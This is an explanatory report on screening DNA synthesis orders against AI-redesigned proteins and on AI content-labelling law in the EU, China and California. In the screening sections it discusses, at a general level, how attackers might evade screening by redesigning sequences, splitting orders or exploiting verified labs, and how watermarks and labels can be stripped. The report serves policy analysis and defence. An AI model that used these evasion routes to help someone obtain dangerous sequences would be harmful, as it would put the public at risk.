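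A second team, which included some of the same researchers, tested whether redesigned proteins still work, using harmless proteins as stand-ins. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that a redesigned protein could have the right predicted shape and still lose its activity. They concluded that the design tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein to evade screening and still work. The laboratory tests also took a lot of time, skill and money, and an attacker would face much the same work because a computer's prediction is not enough to know that a redesigned protein works.

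That is good news, with two reservations. Harmless proteins may not behave like dangerous ones, and "not reliably" leaves room for an occasional success.

The design tools also keep improving, so the measurement needs repeating. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a programme page updated in October 2026, describes much larger tests on enzymes. In one, NIST and its partners measured the activity of more than 30,000 variants from seven AI models. In another, they tested about 40,000 variants from one company's design system in just over two months. At that speed, NIST could notice fairly early if design tools were becoming good enough to defeat screening.

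### Redesigned sequences in pieces

An attacker might order a redesigned sequence in pieces. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested the four updated tools against this tactic in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They divided 5,505 sequences, nearly all of them redesigned, into about 700,000 fragments, and added about 170,000 fragments of harmless sequences to measure false alarms.

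Two of the tools did well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many fragments and the other raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. Wittmann and colleagues concluded that the tools would probably still flag orders from someone who both redesigned a sequence and split it up.

The sample makes this result look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers tested only pieces of redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged when whole. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the tools detect pieces of sequences that most of them had missed.

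A screening tool that is very good at catching natural sequences may be weaker against redesigned ones, and suppliers choosing a tool have no obvious way to decide which threat matters more.

### NIST's tests of tools and suppliers

NIST has built a simpler test of whether software recognises known dangers. Laird and colleagues ran six screening tools on 999 fragments, of which NIST had labelled 499 as sequences of concern and 500 as harmless. The tools appear under letters instead of names:

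| Tool | Sequences of concern missed | Harmless sequences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| B | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| C | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| D | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| E | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| F | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Tool B raised no false alarms but missed 17 sequences of concern, while Tool D missed only one but flagged about 17 harmless sequences. Tool F shows that developers don't always have to accept more false alarms to miss fewer sequences of concern.

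The tools also tended to make different mistakes. When Laird and colleagues took the majority result from the six tools, it was correct for all 999 fragments. A supplier could therefore screen more accurately by running several tools, although it would have to pay for them.

These fragments were fairly easy to classify, because NIST had tried to choose ones whose status was clear. Even so, most disagreements came from different views of what counts as a sequence of concern or from the databases the tools used. Just over half of the false alarms involved a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which has dangerous relatives.

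In August 2025 NIST began monthly tests for suppliers. Each test contains 1,000 sequences: 200 of concern, 200 harmless and 600 ungraded. NIST includes the ungraded sequences to hide which answers count and to try out future questions. To pass, a supplier must flag more than 95% of the sequences of concern and label more than 75% of the graded sequences correctly.

The second requirement is very lenient. A supplier that caught 191 of the 200 sequences of concern could wrongly flag 90 of the 200 harmless ones and still pass, with 301 correct answers out of 400. NIST's priority is to avoid missing dangerous orders, but a supplier with that many false alarms would struggle to do business.

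Actual results are much better. As of July 2026, the median supplier caught 96.75% of the sequences of concern, and the median accuracy was 97.88%. A supplier with those two scores would have flagged about 1% of the harmless sequences. But suppliers that don't screen at all have little reason to take a screening test, so these medians probably overstate how well the industry as a whole screens.

A score on a test set also doesn't measure what a supplier does after the software flags an order. For its work on diagnostic tests, NIST placed twelve orders for DNA containing pieces of viral genomes. Suppliers followed up on nine of them before supplying the DNA and processed the other three without follow-up. NIST says that in those three cases the supplier may not have screened the order, its software may have judged the sequence safe, or it may have recognised NIST as a legitimate customer.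 Zakaria and colleagues cite a more worrying exercise, in which most of the suppliers tested filled an order from a fictitious organisation.

### Agreeing on what to flag

A common test for screening tools requires agreement on which sequences they should flag. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by suppliers, software developers and scientists to reach that agreement. They collected about 1.1 million sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, their unregulated relatives and common laboratory organisms, and ran them through four screening tools.

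The tools' combined results determined how each sequence was classified. A sequence counted as one to flag if at least one tool flagged it and none cleared it, and as harmless if at least two tools cleared it and none flagged it. If one tool flagged it and another cleared it, it was disputed. The rest were labelled "optional" because there was too little evidence to decide.

The tools agreed on 80.5% of the sequences and disagreed on 4.4%, or roughly 48,000. Agreement fell to 52.8% for sequences from the regulated pathogens and toxins, mainly because scientists don't understand many of the genes well enough to judge them.

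The group then wrote shared rules, backed by scientific evidence, and applied them to the collection. This reduced the disputes by 44.3% for regulated viruses, the group's main focus, but by only 10.7% overall. For 2026, the group planned to extend the rules to more bacteria and fungi and to dangerous pathogens that aren't on any list, and to develop criteria based on function.

A shared definition makes suppliers' results comparable and gives a regulator a standard to enforce. It doesn't guarantee that the results are correct, since four tools can all make the same mistake.

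### A million orders

Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when very few customers are malicious. In an example with invented numbers, suppliers receive 1,000,000 orders in a year, 10 of them from people who want to cause harm. The software flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 10,000 orders.

That gives about 10,000 false alarms and 9 real ones. A flagged order therefore has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being malicious:

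9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0009

If each review takes half an hour and costs $30, the suppliers spend about 5,000 hours and $300,000 a year, which averages only 30 cents per order across all orders. The larger problem is that a reviewer who has cleared a thousand harmless orders in a row may clear the next one out of habit. Laird and colleagues call this screener fatigue and warn that it could cause staff to miss a dangerous sequence.

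If developers make the software sensitive enough to flag the tenth malicious order, but false alarms rise to 5%, staff will have 40,000 more orders to review, at an extra cost of $1.2 million. Preventing a single attack with a dangerous virus could justify that cost, but only if reviewers can still recognise the tenth order among 50,000 others.

A review that takes several days would also be very noticeable to a laboratory used to fast delivery. EBRC notes that short pieces of DNA can arrive within 24 hours in many places, and gene-length pieces in about a week. Monrad and colleagues' goals for 2030 include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers as well as better detection.

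Better software can reduce false alarms, but it will still correctly flag a vaccine researcher's order for a gene from a dangerous virus, and only a check on the customer can show that the order is harmless.

Checking customers in advance would also make reviews far more useful. In the original example, suppose 95% of the 10,000 harmless flags come from laboratories that suppliers have already verified, and staff can clear these almost immediately. That leaves about 500 harmless orders and the 9 malicious ones, so the chance that an order under review is malicious rises to about 1 in 57. With the same 5,000 hours, staff could spend nearly ten hours on each order instead of 30 minutes.

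If an attacker works in a verified laboratory, this shortcut may lead staff to clear the attacker's order as quickly as the laboratory's other orders.

### Defences under study

Three problems remain. Short fragments are harder to identify as part of something dangerous because they carry less information. Orders split among suppliers are still hard to detect. According to the 2026 study by Wittmann and colleagues, no software that predicts a sequence's function is ready for suppliers to use on live orders.

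Shared records could help screen divided orders. Abel and colleagues suggest analysing orders together to predict what a customer could assemble from them. Suppliers would then need to share order information, which customers may regard as trade secrets.

SecureDNA, a free and fully automated system, shows that some screening can work without exposing customers' designs. It compares encrypted orders with a shared database of hazards. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) reports a trial on 67 million letters of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. The shared database contains hazards, not records of who ordered what. Even so, sharing it raises difficult questions, including who decides what goes in it, who pays for it and how much of it to keep secret.

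To speed up customer checks, EBRC suggests giving trusted customers a certificate that lets them order certain types of sequences of concern. It also suggests that suppliers involve biosafety staff at the customer's institution, who are better placed to know whether a project is real. NIST could help by specifying how much evidence a customer should provide for each level of risk, which suppliers now have to decide largely for themselves.

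Researchers are also working on better algorithms. *CRC-Screen* (2026), a preprint, describes a system that uses resemblance as only one of three signals. Abel and colleagues want secure research institutions to train models that predict function on sensitive data, then give suppliers only the trained models. Suppliers could then look for dangerous variants without holding a collection of them.

Screening could also happen before anyone places an order. NTI has built a proof of concept that screens requests to AI tools that design proteins to bind to other proteins. It could prevent these tools from producing some dangerous designs, but it covers only one type of tool, and an attacker could use design software without it.

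### Whether screening will keep working

The main reason to doubt screening software is that most of it still relies on a sequence's resemblance to known ones, while AI design tools are making that resemblance less necessary for a protein to work. Wittmann and colleagues expect current screening to become less effective as those tools improve. They write that existing software would become ineffective if a tool could produce working proteins with very little similarity to natural ones. Nobody knows whether software could recognise the function of such a protein from a short fragment alone.

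Screening can be worthwhile even if a very capable attacker could defeat it. A supplier that screens well will probably flag an order for a known dangerous sequence. To avoid this, an attacker has to redesign the sequence, find out whether it still works and get past the customer check. Each step takes time and skill, and a failed attempt may alert the authorities. Abel and colleagues accept that screening can't deal with every biological risk, but they consider it one of the most scalable and effective interventions.

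The evidence so far supports keeping screening software and improving it. The 2025 study found a serious weakness, but the developers fixed much of it, and the laboratory work suggests that it was less dangerous than the computer results implied. Suppliers were also lucky that the people who found the weakness wanted to help them. A mandate that only requires software to pass a test on a fixed set of known sequences would miss the next weakness of this kind. NIST already changes its test sets every month, so it could add newly redesigned sequences as design tools improve, without waiting for the White House to revise its policy.

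## The EU's marking and labelling rules

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required companies that offer generative AI systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Businesses and public bodies that publish deepfakes must tell the audience that AI made them. Both duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, which also requires chatbot providers to ensure that users are told they are talking to an AI, and operators of emotion-recognition systems to inform the people they analyse.

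### Who marks and who labels

Article 50(2) applies to providers, the companies that develop a generative system and offer it in the EU under their own name. It covers free and paid products, wherever the company is based. The provider must mark the system's text, images, audio and video in a form software can read, and must make a means of detection available. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that both are required, so a company that uses a hidden mark but provides no detector is in breach.

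Article 50(4) applies to deployers, who use an AI system professionally and decide how to use it. They must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The audience must be able to notice the label without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The deployer need not intend to deceive anyone. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets "existing" broadly to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented person can qualify, but a video of an elephant driving a car does not. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could adopt a narrower interpretation.

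### Editing, art and editorial review

Providers don't have to mark output when the AI only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. The European Commission's examples include correcting grammar, translating a text, removing red-eye and colourising a black-and-white film. Providers must mark a summary of a text, a replaced face or a person inserted into a photograph. They don't have to mark source code or very short outputs, such as image captions.

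Deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works still need a disclosure, but it can take a form that doesn't spoil the work. A film with a digitally de-aged actor might carry a notice at the start instead of an icon throughout. The ordinary disclosure rule applies if viewers could mistake a satirical video for news, or if a work is both creative and informative.

AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, and the exception lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor signs off. Newspapers can publish many AI-written articles without a label if their editors check them. An inspector can't tell from a finished article whether an editor checked it, and would have to ask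 for the newspaper's internal records.

### What applied in August and what waited until December

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The omnibus gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems they had put on the market before 2 August. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that the delay covers only the marking duty in Article 50(2). A company that launched a generator in September had to mark its output from launch. A business using an older generator had to label its deepfakes from 2 August, even if the generator wasn't yet marking them.

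FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, advises that publishers needn't go back and label content from before that date.

Labelling unlawful content doesn't make it lawful. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also bans AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, as well as systems that could foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. These prohibitions have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

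The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines on 20 July, which left companies only 13 days to study the official interpretation before the duties began. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published on 10 June 2026, gives companies a more detailed way to comply. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the six independent experts who led the drafting concluded that no single marking technique currently meets all the Act's requirements, so signatories must use at least two layers of marking where necessary. The law firm PLMJ describes two of them: digitally signed, time-stamped metadata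 and an imperceptible watermark that is difficult to remove. If someone strips the metadata from a file, the watermark may still identify it.

Text is harder to mark because a person can copy the words without the file. According to a Mondaq article about the Code, providers may use fingerprinting or logging where neither metadata nor a watermark is reliable. A provider would keep a compact identifier or a record of each output and later check whether a text matched. Such records need careful design because, under the guidelines, marking and detection shouldn't involve processing information about the content's creator.

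Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, describes the other commitments for providers. They must offer a detection tool with results that ordinary people can understand, test their marks before putting a generator on the market, and document how they comply. Journalists, researchers and authorities should have access to the tool as well as users. The marks and detectors together must meet four requirements, which the European Commission defines roughly as follows:

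- Effective: the detector finds the provider's marks and helps people recognise AI content.
- Reliable: it distinguishes the provider's AI content accurately under normal conditions.
- Robust: it still does so after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- Interoperable: it works across different companies' systems.

The definitions don't include an error rate for any of these. Until a common standard exists, a provider may use its own watermark detector, as long as the detector is interoperable with those of other providers. The guidelines also treat the moment someone decides to check content as the "first exposure", when the provider must supply the information. A hidden mark is therefore of little use to a viewer who doesn't think to check, unless a website or app checks for it automatically.

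Deployers can use a free EU icon for the visible label. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary code of practice to help label content* describes three versions, one each for deepfakes, content generated entirely by AI and content partly altered by AI. Signatories must place the icon or an equivalent label where people will notice it under normal conditions. The label should be part of the content unless the website or app can display it on top.

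The duties differ by type of content:

| Content | What the provider marks | What the deployer labels |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Generated or substantially altered text, except source code and very short outputs | Text on matters of public interest, unless it meets the conditions for editorial review |
| Images | New images and substantial alterations | Deepfakes, with an icon or equivalent label |
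| Audio | Generated speech, music and other sound | Deepfakes, with a spoken notice where a visual label is impossible |
| Video | Both the pictures and any sound | Deepfakes, with an icon or equivalent label; a spoken notice can be added |
| Sources | European Commission; Jones Day | European Commission; Munch; Jones Day |

### Who signed, and what signing achieves

According to the law firm Morais Leitão, the Commission gave the Code a favourable opinion on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate the next day. The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Its later list has 95 signatories to the section for providers and 192 to the section for deployers, and many organisations signed both.

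OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Meta all signed the providers' section. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code on general-purpose models a year earlier. xAI, which signed part of that code, isn't on the list for this one. The deployers that signed include Lufthansa, several Lithuanian and Greek news sites, and the European Court of Auditors.

Meta and Google signed with reservations. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) reports Meta's warning that a growing array of labels could end up "overwhelming people", and Google's concern about adding regulatory complexity while the technology is unsettled. Meta's warning is reasonable, since people may stop noticing an icon that appears on nearly everything. But it applies mainly to visible labels, since hidden marks don't clutter the screen, and the Act requires visible labels only for deepfakes and some text.

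According to the European Commission, signatories can rely on the Code throughout the EU, while national authorities will individually assess any other methods a company uses. This gives companies operating in many countries a strong reason to sign. However, signing doesn't guarantee compliance. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, notes that authorities can investigate what signatories do and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

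### An AI-made video of a politician

Suppose a campaign agency in Madrid uses an online generator to make a realistic video of a finance minister announcing a pension cut, though she never announced one.

The company behind the generator is the provider. If it follows the Code, it attaches signed metadata to the file, puts a watermark in the pictures and the sound, and offers a tool that can detect these marks. The company must mark the video even if it is based in California and offers the service for free.

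As the deployer, the agency must label the video clearly from the moment a viewer first sees it. If viewers are likely to join partway through, a notice at the start isn't enough, and the agency should repeat it where possible.

A newspaper then posts the agency's video on its website. The newspaper had no control over how the agency used AI, so the European Commission doesn't consider it a deployer. The guidelines encourage it to preserve the marks and inform its readers. Article 50 doesn't require this, but journalistic standards or other laws may. If the agency illegally left off the label, a suspicious reader could try the provider's detector, though the metadata may not have survived the upload.

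If the newspaper's own staff generate the video, however, the newspaper is the deployer and must label the deepfake. An editor's review does not remove this duty, because the exception for editorial review covers only text.

A private individual who makes the same video for purely personal reasons and posts it on social media has no duty to label it under the AI Act. The newspaper has no such duty either if it only reposts the video. A realistic fake of a minister could therefore reach millions of people without anyone who published it breaking Article 50. The largest online platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to reduce risks to elections and public debate. That law lists prominent marking of deepfakes, whether or not AI produced them, as one measure the platforms can take.

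### "As far as this is technically feasible"

The Act requires marks to meet the four quality requirements only "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers can take account of the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. According to the European Commission, a method is feasible if a provider could implement it with currently available technology. The test is objective, so a standard method still counts as feasible for a start-up with too few engineers to implement it. The state of the art means accepted good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. Providers must update their marks as the state of the art advances.

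This wording lets the rule adapt without any amendment to the Act. If a cheap watermark that survives someone filming a screen becomes standard in 2028, a company whose watermark doesn't could fall short of the law. The wording also doesn't require a robust watermark for short texts before anyone knows how to make one.

Accepted good practice depends heavily on what the leading providers do. If all of them use watermarks that disappear when someone crops an image, a regulator will struggle to show that one company should have done better. The Code helps by asking for two layers of marking, although these could both be easy to remove. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

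The rule is clear enough to deal with an image generator that leaves its images unmarked or has no detector, but too vague to settle most disputes about a weak mark. A technical standard could fix this by requiring, for example, that detectors find 95% of marks after ordinary compression and wrongly flag no more than 1 in 10,000 human-made photographs. Standards bodies could tighten these figures as the technology improved. The guidelines already anticipate harmonised standards.

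### Models that users can run themselves

The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but Article 50 still applies to them. The article does not explicitly cover a model on its own. The European Commission encourages developers who publish only a model's weights to build in marking, but they don't have to. If another company turns the model into an image app and offers it to the public, that company becomes the provider and must mark the images.

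A provider can add marks through the model itself, during generation or afterwards. If separate code adds the mark afterwards, anyone who runs the software on their own computer can delete that code. The Code commits signatories to making marks as hard to remove as they can, but they have much less control once users can edit the program. A person who modifies such a system and puts it into service under their own name takes on the provider's duty, though a fraudster is unlikely to comply.

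Marking built into the weights would be harder to remove, and some developers of open-weight models may try it. Black Forest Labs and Mistral, which both release open-weight models, have signed the providers' section. The guidelines also suggest that marking could be part of how a developer reduces risk under Article 55, but only for models with systemic risk. Many image generators are probably too small or specialised to qualify.

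Marks will still help identify fakes made with the commercial services that people without technical skills tend to use. But generators that don't mark their output will remain available, so failing to detect a mark won't prove that a video is real.

### Enforcement since August

The AI Office's formal requests to AI developers in August were not about marking under Article 50. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that national authorities and the AI Office share responsibility for the article, and that the Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive competence in some cases.

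The delay for older generators also meant that, until 2 December, authorities could enforce the marking rule in Article 50(2) only against systems that had reached the market since 2 August. Deployers had no such delay, so authorities could investigate an unlabelled deepfake from 2 August.

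## Labelling rules in China and California

The rules in China and California also impose duties on websites that merely carry AI-made content, unlike Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels and make platforms look for unmarked AI content. California's AI Transparency Act, in effect since 2 August 2026, relies mainly on hidden marks, which large platforms must read and display from 1 January 2027.

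### What a label looks like in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the labelling Measures on 7 March 2025 with the ministries for industry and public security and the broadcasting regulator, according to its *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect with the Measures. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a newsletter article with a translation of the standard, says that such standards carry almost the authority of law. They can matter more than the law to compliance staff because they give exact instructions.

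The Measures, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), require a visible label on output from services that could confuse or mislead the public. The standard's examples include chatbots, voice imitation, face-swapping, and image, music and video generators. The list ends with any other service that generates or significantly alters content, so it leaves out very few consumer products. The form of the label depends on the medium:

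- Text carries words such as "AI generated" at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle. A superscript "AI" is also allowed.
- An image carries the words at its edge or corner, in letters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side.
- A video shows words of the same relative size from its opening frame, for at least two seconds.
- Audio carries a spoken notice at normal speed, or a rhythm of short, long, short, short.

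On a phone video 1,080 pixels wide, the label's letters must be at least 54 pixels high. An inspector can measure that, unlike the EU code's call for "robust" marks. But the label has to appear for only two seconds at the start of the video, and later labels are optional, so a person who cuts off the opening may remove the only visible one. The audio rhythm is Morse code for "AI", which few listeners are likely to know.

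The generator must also write a hidden label into the file's metadata, in a field called "AIGC". It records:

- whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated, as a 1, 2 or 3;
- the name or code of the company that generated it, and that company's unique number for this piece of content;
- the name or code of the platform that distributed it, and the platform's own number for it.

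Two more fields can hold security information, such as a digital signature, but signing is optional. The Measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Digital Policy Alert records that the national standards committee adopted its guide to writing the label into image files on 28 August 2025, only four days before the rules took effect.

### How Chinese platforms must sort uploads

A platform has to check each upload and place AI content in one of three classes:

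1. Confirmed: the metadata contains a hidden label. The platform adds a conspicuous notice that the content is AI-generated.
2. Possible: there is no hidden label, but the user declares that AI made the content. The platform's notice says that it might be AI-generated.
3. Suspected: there is no hidden label or declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI. The notice says that the content is suspected of being AI-generated.

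In each case the platform adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata. It must also give users a way to label their own posts, and users must declare AI content when they publish it.

A user's own declaration that content is AI-generated counts only as "possible". This cautious wording has some value, because someone who wanted to discredit a genuine recording could upload it with a false declaration.

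The "suspected" class is the most ambitious part of the system because it can catch content from a generator that never marked its output. It depends on detection software, for which the Measures set no maximum error rate. They also provide no appeal procedure for a photographer whose real picture is labelled "suspected", and only require in general terms that improper labelling not harm other people's rights. A platform more worried about the regulator than about its users has good reason to label too much.

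Before an app reaches the public, the app store must ask whether it offers generative AI and, if so, review its labelling materials. Companies must also submit those materials when they file their algorithms with the government or undergo a safety assessment. The Measures set no fines of their own. Regulators punish violations under other laws, so the penalty depends on which law they use.

If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the generator may supply one after explaining the user's duties in the service agreement, and must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. This exception doesn't cover the hidden label. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or conceal either label, or offer others a tool for doing so.

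### California's three laws

California's legislature created the AI Transparency Act in 2024 with SB 942 and has amended it twice. AB 853, passed in 2025, extended it to platforms and cameras and delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2025). SB 1000 changed the Act's duties on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect.

In its original form, the Act covered generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Providers had to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible one, and supply a free tool for checking whether content came from their own system. According to TechInformed, text generators counted as covered systems, but none of these duties applied to text. On 18 August, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* that some of the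 required checking tools were missing.

According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold, so the Act now covers any generator that is publicly accessible in California. The hidden disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove" and work with recognised industry standards. Like the EU's rule, the duty applies only as far as technically feasible. Minor changes such as cropping or adjusting colour don't trigger it.

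A free "disclosure verification tool" replaces the detection tool. It still checks only for the provider's own output, so a person with a suspicious picture might have to try one company's tool after another. SB 1000 may ease this problem by letting providers rely on a third party's tool, which could serve many generators.

The amendment also removed the visible disclosure. State senator Josh Becker, who wrote both SB 942 and SB 1000, argued that visible labels make people assume unlabelled content is authentic. His statement appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of the bill. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, replied that visible labels remain the quickest way for consumers to see where content came from.

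Becker's worry also applies to hidden marks once platforms start displaying what they find. Still, California lost fairly little by giving up the visible label, since it was optional and users who wanted to deceive people would have left it off. Visible notices will return in advertising on 1 January 2027, when any advertisement that prominently features an invented AI performer must clearly disclose it, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026).

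### Platforms, download sites and cameras in California

AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) sets out the later duties, which apply from 1 January 2027 to social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. These platforms must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users clearly what it shows and let them inspect it. They must not knowingly strip such data from uploads, as far as technically feasible. They don't have to ask users whether AI made a post, or to search unmarked posts for traces of AI.

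From the same date, a website that offers generative models for download must not knowingly supply one that doesn't add the required disclosures. This closes part of the gap that Article 50 leaves for models published on their own, though the ban doesn't cover a website that is unaware a model lacks the disclosures.

A provider that licenses its system to other companies must end the licence or send a warning within 72 hours of knowing that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marks. A licensee that receives the warning has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee doesn't report having done either, the provider must report the licensee to the attorney general. Providers don't have to monitor their licensees, so the procedure starts only when someone brings them the evidence.

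California's requirements for camera makers take effect last. Any phone, camera or voice recorder first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028 must by default add a hidden record of its manufacturer, its model and the time of recording to the content it captures. People will keep using older devices for years, so a missing record will be weak evidence of whether a photograph is real.

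The two systems would treat a realistic fake video of a flooded railway station very differently. In China, if a user trims off the opening label and uploads the file, the platform still labels it as "confirmed" AI-generated, because the hidden label survives in the metadata. If the user films the video from a screen, the new file has no hidden label, so the platform has to look for traces of AI, which it may not find.

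In California, a platform would read the hidden mark in the original file of an AI-generated flood video and show it to viewers. A copy filmed from a screen could cause more trouble there than in China. If the user filmed it with a phone made in 2028, the phone would add an accurate record that a camera captured the footage, and the platform would have to tell viewers so. Many of them would take that to mean the flood happened.

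### The designs compared

| Place | Who carries the duty | What platforms must do | How users are identified | Penalties | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generators, platforms, app stores and users | Read hidden labels, look for other traces of AI, and add visible notices | Users declare AI content; reference numbers can link a file to a company's records | Set by other laws | AGORA; Geopolitechs |
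| California | Generators; large platforms and download sites from 2027; camera makers from 2028 | Detect and display standard provenance data; not knowingly strip it | No user declaration; strict limits on personal data | $5,000 per violation, counted daily for most of those covered | AGORA; Morrison Foerster |
| India, from 20 February 2026 | Services that create synthetic media; large social media platforms | Ask users to declare synthetic content, check the answer and label it | User declaration; metadata identifies the service used | Possible loss of legal immunity for users' posts | Amended Information Technology Rules |
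| South Korea, from 22 January 2026 | Businesses that offer generative AI | No separate duty to check uploads | No user declaration | Fines of up to 30 million won, after a grace period | AI Basic Act |

California's penalty is small for a large company. If a provider failed to offer a verification tool for a whole year, and a court counted one violation a day, it would owe about $1.8 million, which is less than 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion. Penalties would be much larger if courts counted every unmarked image as a separate violation. Only the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue.

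The Chinese and Californian marks may also fail to work together. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, points out that Meta, Apple, Google and others identify AI images with an IPTC metadata property, which C2PA has also adopted. China uses a separate "AIGC" field. A company that sells a generator in both places will probably have to write both records into each file, and a Californian platform that reads only C2PA could miss a file that carries only the Chinese record.

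### Compelled speech in the United States

A law that makes a company attach a statement to its product may violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. As of early December 2026, no company appears to have challenged the AI Transparency Act in court, but cases about other laws suggest how a challenge might go.

In February 2026 a court sided with companies and blocked a Texas law requiring warnings on foods with certain ingredients. Mondaq's *Consumer-Packaged Goods Companies Gain Ground Against State Labeling Mandates* explains that the judge applied the strictest constitutional test because the state had dictated the exact words. NetChoice, a technology trade group, is making a similar argument against California's mental-health warnings for social media. It says the warnings would force services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according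 to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

A Montana case comes closer to AI labelling. The state's 2025 law on election deepfakes requires disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A former state legislator and his political committee faced complaints over mailers that showed candidates holding pride flags. In September a federal judge found that the law probably violated the plaintiffs' free-speech rights, partly because of its exceptions for satire and parody. Her order protects only the plaintiffs, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026), so Montana can still enforce the law against others.

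California can answer that courts are more lenient toward laws that require a business to disclose plain facts about what it sells. Mondaq's *S.D.N.Y. Upholds New York’s Social Media Content Moderation Disclosure Law* describes the test: the information must be factual and uncontroversial, and the requirement must reasonably serve a legitimate interest without being unduly burdensome. A New York judge applied this test in August 2026 to uphold a disclosure law on social media companies' moderation policies. In 2024, the federal appeals court for California ruled the opposite way on a nearly identical Californian law. This disagreement makes a Supreme Court ruling more likely.

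AB 2013, another Californian disclosure law, requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI asked a court to block it, but the judge refused in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the summaries help consumers choose between models. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that he found only that xAI hadn't justified an emergency order and left open whether the law is constitutional. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeals judges also seemed sceptical of xAI's case in November.

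The AI Transparency Act looks easier to defend than Montana's law. A generator's name and the date are plain facts, the state doesn't dictate the wording of a warning, and the duty to disclose them doesn't depend on whether an image is political or satirical. The platforms' duty is somewhat harder to defend, because they must display a statement beside other people's speech.

If a court chose a stricter test, California might have to prove that the marks work. The state failed to prove this kind of claim for its recycling label rules in July 2026, when a judge found no evidence that the rules would materially advance the state's goals. According to the California State Assembly, TechNet and another industry group had already objected to AB 853, arguing that watermarking and provenance are immature technologies. That objection would be stronger in court if the marks vanished in ordinary use.

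The federal government could also bring a challenge. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported in January that the Justice Department had formed a team to contest such laws. In April the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*. The Colorado law concerns discrimination in areas such as hiring and housing, so the case is a poor guide to how a court would treat a marking requirement.

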